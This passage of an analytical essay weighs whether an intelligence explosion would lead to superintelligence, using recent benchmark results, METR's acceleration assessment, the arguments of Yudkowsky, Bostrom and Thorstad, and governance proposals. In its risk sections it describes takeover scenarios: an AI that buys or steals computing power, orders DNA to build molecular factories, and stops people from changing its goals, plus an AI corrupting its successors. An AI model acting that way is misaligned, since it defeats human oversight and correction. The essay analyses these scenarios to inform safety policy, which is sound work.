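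For *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave 50 unpublished physics research calculations to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers initially counted as wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

Medical diagnosis is further from mathematics and code. A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time. The physicians were right 36 per cent of the time, even though they could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.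 Diagnosis is only one part of medicine, and generalists are not the best human diagnosticians of rare diseases, so the results do not establish the superintelligence named in the title of Microsoft's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

The following table compares these results with the weaker ones from AI research.

| Work | Result | How anyone can tell what is right |
|---|---|---|
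| Open problems in mathematics | 32 of the top 100 resolved in six months | A program can check a formal proof |
| Calculations in theoretical physics | 49 of 50 correct | A program can compare answers, but experts have to work out the right ones first |
| Diagnosis of simulated cases | 83% and 80%, well above physicians | The correct diagnosis is already on record |
| Designing tests of AI | None useful | Experts judge |
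| Grading philosophical arguments | Worse than people | Experts judge, and often disagree |
| Open-ended AI research | Two papers, both rejected | Experts judge after months of work on the question |

AI did best where each question had a definite answer. Formal proofs are the only items a program can check without being given the answer. For physics and diagnosis, people first had to establish the answers, but a computer could then use them to grade any number of attempts.

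This comparison is biased toward fields with definite answers, where success is easiest to measure. AI might already be an excellent mediator or a terrible one, and we couldn't tell which from any benchmark with much confidence. The table is therefore better evidence that AI far exceeds people in some fields than that it falls short in all the others.

Still, superintelligence requires AI to excel in nearly all fields, and an AI can be strong in some fields but surprisingly weak in others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call current models "jagged" because they perform like experts at many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Morris and colleagues propose measuring this unevenness directly. An average score can hide it. A model that scores 100 on nine tasks and 10 on the tenth has the same average,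 91, as a model that scores 91 on all ten.

### Do gains in one field cause gains in another?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that the largest pattern in these scores was a common factor, a single underlying quantity that predicts how well a model does across many tests. The next largest pattern distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from others. Anthropic's Claude models at the time were typical of this group.

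A common factor does not prove that skills spread from one field to another. As Burnham recognised, it could also appear because developers work on every benchmark at once. Children who know more words also tend to have bigger feet, because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models tend to have more computing power behind them and better training data in every field, so their scores in law and programming could rise together even if learning to program did not improve their knowledge of law.

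A better test is to train a model in only one field and see what happens in others. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), training versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on only mathematical problems. The versions trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, but those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. The researchers also compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, and most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields.

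The experiment shows that practice on checkable problems can improve other work, though the result depends on the training method. But the model was small by current standards, and many of the other tests, such as science questions and coding, also had definite answers, which makes them much closer to mathematics than work such as diplomacy is.

Judgement about research is a harder test, and the evidence on it is mixed. Claude's success rate at choosing a next step rose from 51 to 64 per cent in five months, which suggests that gains can extend to work that a program can't score. METR's finding that models are improving on such tasks supports this. But neither result shows why the models improved. They may have learned better judgement from practice at coding, or their developers may have found better examples of human judgement to train them on.

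### Self-improvement or general scaling

For similar reasons, simultaneous progress in mathematics, physics and medicine doesn't show that self-improvement spreads. AI could improve at all three because companies build more data centres, pay more experts to write training examples and have more human researchers look for better methods. OpenAI's September report shows how hard it is to separate these causes. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments as they used coding agents more, but the company's computing power also grew significantly over the same period.

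METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to separate them, using unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions.

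Even if METR is right, AI may be responsible for much less than half of current progress. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, AI accounts for just over a quarter of the current pace. With a speed-up of 1.3, it would account for about 12 per cent, and with a speed-up of 3, about a third. These are rough minimums, because AI may account for much more than half of the increase and was already helping a little in the earlier period.

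The public part of METR's case also relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index could rise twice as fast without every ability behind it doing so. For example, a large gain in coding could raise the score while persuasion or medical judgement hardly changed.

However, general scaling also supports the conditional, even though it is a rival explanation. Human AI researchers who couldn't have solved those 32 mathematical problems built systems that helped to solve them. This is strong evidence that skilled AI researchers, whether people or machines, can produce abilities they lack. If AI systems take over from these researchers, they can use the same methods and perhaps improve on them.

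Faster AI research may not bring skill at other work if that skill also depends on computing power and data from experts. In a software-driven explosion, AI research speeds up enormously while the supply of computing power stays fixed. If AI's recent progress in medicine came mainly from better algorithms, such an explosion should speed up that progress greatly. But if it came mainly from larger computers and from doctors who wrote down how they reason, research could go a hundred times faster while the supply of both grew far more slowly. AI researchers could try to compensate with simulated patients or methods that learn from fewer cases. That should work better for diagnosis, where a large stock of past cases can reveal mistakes, than for predicting how a country will react to a new treaty.

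## Which combinations of belief are consistent, and what each implies for risk

Whether there will be an intelligence explosion and whether there will be superintelligence are separate questions, so a person can expect both, either one alone, or neither.

| Position | Explosion? | Superintelligence? | Compatible with the conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stall | Yes | No | No |
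| Gradual arrival | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | Yes |

All four combinations are consistent if "intelligence explosion" means only a self-reinforcing acceleration. Only one of them, an explosion that stalls before reaching superintelligence, conflicts with the claim that an intelligence explosion entails superintelligence. Many disputes about whether AI can rapidly improve itself are therefore not about that claim.

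### Runaway

The best-known defenders of a runaway are Yudkowsky and Bostrom. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi and his team started in Chicago in December 1942, to introduce the problem. A chain reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

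The pace was manageable only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to ask how much further improvement each improvement in AI makes possible, and how soon, without claiming that AI behaves like uranium.

He supports a high answer with two comparisons. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to become drastically harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". People also invented farming, science and computers, but could not use these advances to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. AI can improve itself in comparable ways, so he expects its growth to be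 "sharply above human growth curves".

These are reasons to expect fast growth, but even fast growth ends when the sources of further improvement run out. To get from growth to superintelligence, Yudkowsky relies on a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computing power. By the time those easy gains run out, it can predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, uses the results to build molecular factories, and then builds much faster computers. At every stage, the AI already has the ability to get past the next limit.

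The scenario shows how a runaway could get past its limits, but not that the necessary abilities would arrive in time. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, though it was a specialist program that could do hardly anything else. The achievement therefore didn't require the great general ability that Yudkowsky had used it as a sign of.

Bostrom's 2014 book puts the case for a runaway as a ratio, which Thorstad sets out:

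rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does the work itself, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, I grows at a rate proportional to I² and passes every finite level before a fixed date.

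Bostrom uses history to support the steeper assumption. If computing systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, recalcitrance must have fallen in proportion to 1/I. He thinks the rise to superintelligence would very likely take between minutes and a few years.

The engineer Eric Drexler also fits here because he accepts both fast recursive improvement and superintelligent ability. He disputes only the form they would take, rejecting the idea of a single machine that rewrites itself. He expects AI to take over AI research task by task, producing a growing collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones. The collection could eventually perform at a superintelligent level in almost every field, though no program in it would need long-term goals or the ability to modify itself.

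### Stall

It is hard to find anyone who forecasts a stall outright. Ord doesn't predict one, but his study for Forethought shows that it is possible, because AI could become more efficient without limit and still be worse than people at some work.

Some recent sceptics seem to forecast a stall but actually doubt the explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay of March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to the work of building their successors. But he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, for three reasons:

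- **Narrow automation.** AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data. The best researchers have to improve many things at once without spoiling any of them.
- **Too many similar agents.** Copies of similar models propose similar ideas, and someone has to direct them. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day.
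- **Company politics.** People will continue to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

Lambert thinks AI could still become able to replace most remote workers, and he expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. He doesn't discuss whether an intelligence explosion would reach superintelligence. In October, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. This is some evidence against his forecast, but a doubled pace is still far from an explosion.

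*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, another 2026 essay, accepts that AI models will improve faster but doubts that the whole economy will change as quickly, because economic change depends on how fast people adopt the models. That doubt is about the technology's effects, so it doesn't bear on how capable the models will become. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* comes closer to forecasting a stall, since it describes an obstacle between self-improvement and superintelligence, though the obstacle may only cause a delay.

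Someone who did forecast a stall would have to reject at least one of these claims:

- There is no ceiling between the level where the explosion starts and superintelligence.
- The explosion makes AI systems more able, and not just faster, cheaper or more numerous.
- Skill at AI research brings skill at nearly all other cognitive work.

The last is probably the easiest to reject, because the evidence for it is mixed and comes mostly from work with clear right answers. But pointing to something AI does badly today isn't enough to reject it. Suppose human researchers would need 40 years to find out how AI can learn a skill from a handful of examples. If AI makes research ten times as fast, they and their AI systems would need only four. Most current weaknesses would therefore cause a pause at worst, as in Forethought's "bumpy" scenario.

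A lasting stall requires an obstacle that faster research can't remove. One candidate is the limited amount of information in a fixed set of observations. Another is work in which feedback takes years, such as judging whether a peace treaty will hold, although AI might learn to do this well from historical cases.

Someone can also accept all three claims and forecast a stall because they expect people to interrupt the explosion. In that case, a political decision prevents superintelligence, and anyone forecasting the stall is predicting that the decision will hold.

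### Gradual arrival

Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion, by three of the four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe.

Greenblatt's estimates, which he made for a different purpose, provide a good argument for gradual arrival. They imply that six years of progress at the recent pace would take AI from slightly below the best human researchers to far above them, even if progress never accelerated. But the recent pace depends on rapid growth in spending on chips and researchers, which may not last another six years.

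Hanson is harder to place. Yudkowsky attributes to him a view that Yudkowsky calls "intelligence combustion", though Hanson has not confirmed that he holds it. On this view, AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, which speeds up economic growth. No single AI system can get far ahead of the rest, because each matters little compared with an economy of billions of people. Hanson predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

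An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. If much of that growth came from AI that improves AI, it would count as an intelligence explosion under many of the definitions that don't specify what level of intelligence AI must reach. Yudkowsky points out that Hanson's model of an economy run by software copies of human brains contains no mind more intelligent than any existing person. Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky therefore seems mainly about whether one AI system could pull far ahead of everyone else, and the model leaves open whether superintelligence would follow.

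*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) gives a reason to expect a slow transition. It distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved enormously. The paper also argues that people differ more in techne than in intelligence. If machines ever surpass human techne, the transition is therefore likely to be prolonged.

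How suddenly AI seems to overtake people depends partly on how much human ability varies. Suppose AI improves tenfold a year on some scale. If the ablest people score only twice as high as the least able, AI will go from the level of the least able to that of the ablest in under four months, and it will look like a sudden leap. If they score a thousand times as high, it will take three years.

This is a good reason to expect a slow transition if the pace is steady, but it doesn't show that the pace will be steady. If AI research became ten times as fast, AI would cross even the wider range in under four months. The argument also covers only how long AI takes to pass people, not how far beyond them it will eventually get. Jebari and Lundborg's view is therefore closest to gradual arrival, but only if machines do surpass human techne.

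### Neither

Thorstad makes the most developed case against an explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but rejects the claim that its growth could accelerate for long enough to make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He could consistently accept that growth might accelerate but stall before that level, or that AI might reach it gradually, but his reasons count against both accelerating growth and reaching that level.

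He first argues that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so it requires much stronger evidence than a few suggestive considerations. He then argues that ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't solve this problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

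He adds that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop most kinds of growth. The transistors in the best chips, for example, are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His last reason is that ability rises much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, a claim few people would accept. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

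Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's account of the history. The research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so effort was far from constant. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, not falling.

That conclusion depends on whether effort is measured per doubling or per added transistor. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold over the period. The effort per doubling rose 18-fold, but the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, not per doubling. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, his ratio would still make it grow roughly as dI/dt = kI^1.8, which passes every finite level by a fixed date.

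Correcting the history is therefore not enough to rule out a runaway. The case against one relies mainly on Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, and that claim depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. For example, a linear gain in chess ratings is an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

Even if the claim is right, it is as consistent with an intelligence explosion that stalls short of superintelligence as it is with neither happening. AI could become millions of times as efficient, and do vastly more research, while its ability rose only modestly. Thorstad's strongest argument against an intelligence explosion is therefore also one of the best arguments against the view that an explosion entails superintelligence.

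Other sceptics rely more on the historical record. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an older essay, predicts that the progress of generative AI will flatten out "well short of superhuman AGI" until researchers add abilities such as memory. It also points out that every self-reinforcing process in Earth's history has eventually reached a limit. Some of those limits were a long way off, though. Oxygen-producing microbes didn't multiply forever, but they still changed the whole atmosphere.

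El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that there had been "exactly zero instances" of sustained self-improvement by November 2025. Neither of the two graphs he presents as evidence is convincing. One shows AI's errors falling smoothly, with no sign of acceleration, but he calculated the curve by applying a known formula to the growth in computing power, so it would have been smooth whatever had happened.

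The other graph shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. No model can score above 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum. El Louadi's claim that people had devised every major new design was more persuasive when he made it than it is now, because AI has since taken on much more of the research.

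The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also closest to this position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They think that power, the ability to change the world, matters more than intelligence, and that people have always gained power through technology. They also make the testable prediction that AI will be at most slightly better than trained people at forecasting elections and other political events, and at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, these two abilities will be important exceptions to superintelligence.

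### What each position implies for catastrophic risk

An intelligence explosion is the basis of the best-known argument that AI could end human civilisation. Yudkowsky adds three claims: an intelligent system can have almost any goal, human values are too complicated for any simple instruction to capture, and almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire energy and materials and to stop anyone from changing its goals. On this argument, if the first AI to undergo an explosion has the wrong goals, people will have no time to correct it.

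Bostrom adds that a single project would probably pull so far ahead that its AI could take control of the world. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with good goals could use the same power well, so he doesn't consider disaster inevitable. He thinks a faster explosion mainly makes the outcome depend more on what people do beforehand.

Thorstad argues that anyone who doesn't assume an intelligence explosion has to do more to show that AI poses an existential risk. If AI improves slowly, competitors can catch up and governments can react. If it ends up less powerful, it may not be able to destroy humanity even if it tries. He notes that many experts doubt that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would do so. And if powerful AI is far off, safety work based on today's systems may be useless by the time it arrives.

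If superintelligence arrives gradually, people have more time to prepare, but the AI they eventually have to control is just as powerful. If an intelligence explosion stalls before superintelligence, AI ends up less powerful, but people have very little time to prepare for it. Only someone who expects neither an intelligence explosion nor superintelligence can count on both more time and less powerful AI. It has also become harder to argue that an intelligence explosion is far off, since AI companies are now trying to automate their own research within a few years.

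Jebari and Lundborg think their argument for a slow transition implies that human organisations could control AI, so they recommend working on ways to do that. This seems reasonable for the period when AI is overtaking people, but it is less reassuring afterwards, because a slow transition could still end with AI far more capable than any organisation.

A stall might seem much safer than a runaway, but Ord argues that speed alone could be very dangerous. He imagines that AI makes AI research ten times as fast and that nothing else about its growth changes. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress. He gives several reasons to worry:

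- **Slow safeguards.** AI's abilities may advance faster than safety research, company decisions and public understanding. If a law took two years to pass, AI would have advanced by 20 years' worth in the meantime.
- **Larger jumps.** Progress from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took nearly four years, and the same amount would take about four and a half months. If companies released models as often as before, each would be a much bigger advance on the last, and society might never see the intermediate systems whose mistakes it could have learned from.
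- **Wider gaps between companies.** A company three months behind the leader would be behind by two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace, which could allow the leader to take everything.

Ord also warns that one AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. This danger arises whenever people let AI build the next AI without checking the result well enough, even if progress doesn't speed up.

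None of these dangers requires superintelligence. They don't strictly require an explosion either, because a single jump to a faster but constant pace would be enough. One of Thorstad's arguments gives good reason to doubt an explosion but still allows the jump that Ord describes. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process can become up to ten times as fast.

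Faster research could create dangers outside the AI industry too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, possibly leading to new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that use AI to stay in power. Many tireless, expert-level AI researchers might be enough to invent such weapons. Thorstad's doubt that AI could destroy humanity still applies, but these weapons and autocracies could do terrible harm without killing everyone.

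People who expect neither an explosion nor superintelligence worry about other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about accidents, misuse, inequality and the concentration of power, and they recommend making society more resilient. El Louadi goes further, arguing that talk of extinction distracts people from job losses, surveillance and the power of a few large companies. But these problems would be just as real in a world heading for an intelligence explosion, so they are not evidence against one.

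### Rules for the process and rules for the level

Governments could regulate how people build AI or limit how capable it becomes. Anthropic has warned that self-improving systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared" (Der Spiegel, 2026).

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, is about the process. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more specific rule, under which a company that builds a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

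In Ord's terms, the wait would set a minimum generation time. A 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. The wait would rule out growth that passes every finite level by a fixed date, and would give people time to test each model. But it wouldn't limit how much AI improves in each round. Six rounds would multiply capability by 64 if it doubled each time, and by a million if it rose tenfold each time.

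The rule's effect would also depend on what counts as "much stronger". A company could release a series of slightly stronger models and never have to wait, unless the rule compared each one with the last model that had completed a wait. Ord suggests governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly the rounds were getting shorter.

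The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, concerns a level of capability. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and calls for a ban on developing it until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely.

| Case | A wait between rounds | A ban on superintelligence |
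|---|---|---|
| A runaway | Slows it | Forbids it, if inspectors notice in time |
| A stall after AI research becomes ten times as fast | Slows the research | Misses it |
| People build superintelligence with larger computers and little help from AI | Misses it | Forbids it |
| A company runs millions of copies of an existing expert-level model | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| A specialised AI system designs a biological weapon | Misses it | Misses it |

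Amodei's full proposal would cover more cases than the wait alone. It also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, so a government could stop people from training a dangerous system even if AI had hardly helped to build it. A ban with a lower threshold, such as Sanders and Casar's, would probably cover the millions of expert-level copies, but perhaps also models people already use every day.

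A ban on superintelligence is also much easier to enforce if AI progresses slowly. By Greenblatt's estimates, AI would take two years at the recent pace to go from barely above the best human researchers to about 3 standard deviations above them, which would give inspectors some time to notice. If progress were ten times as fast, they would have about ten weeks, and a single one of Amodei's waits could last that long.
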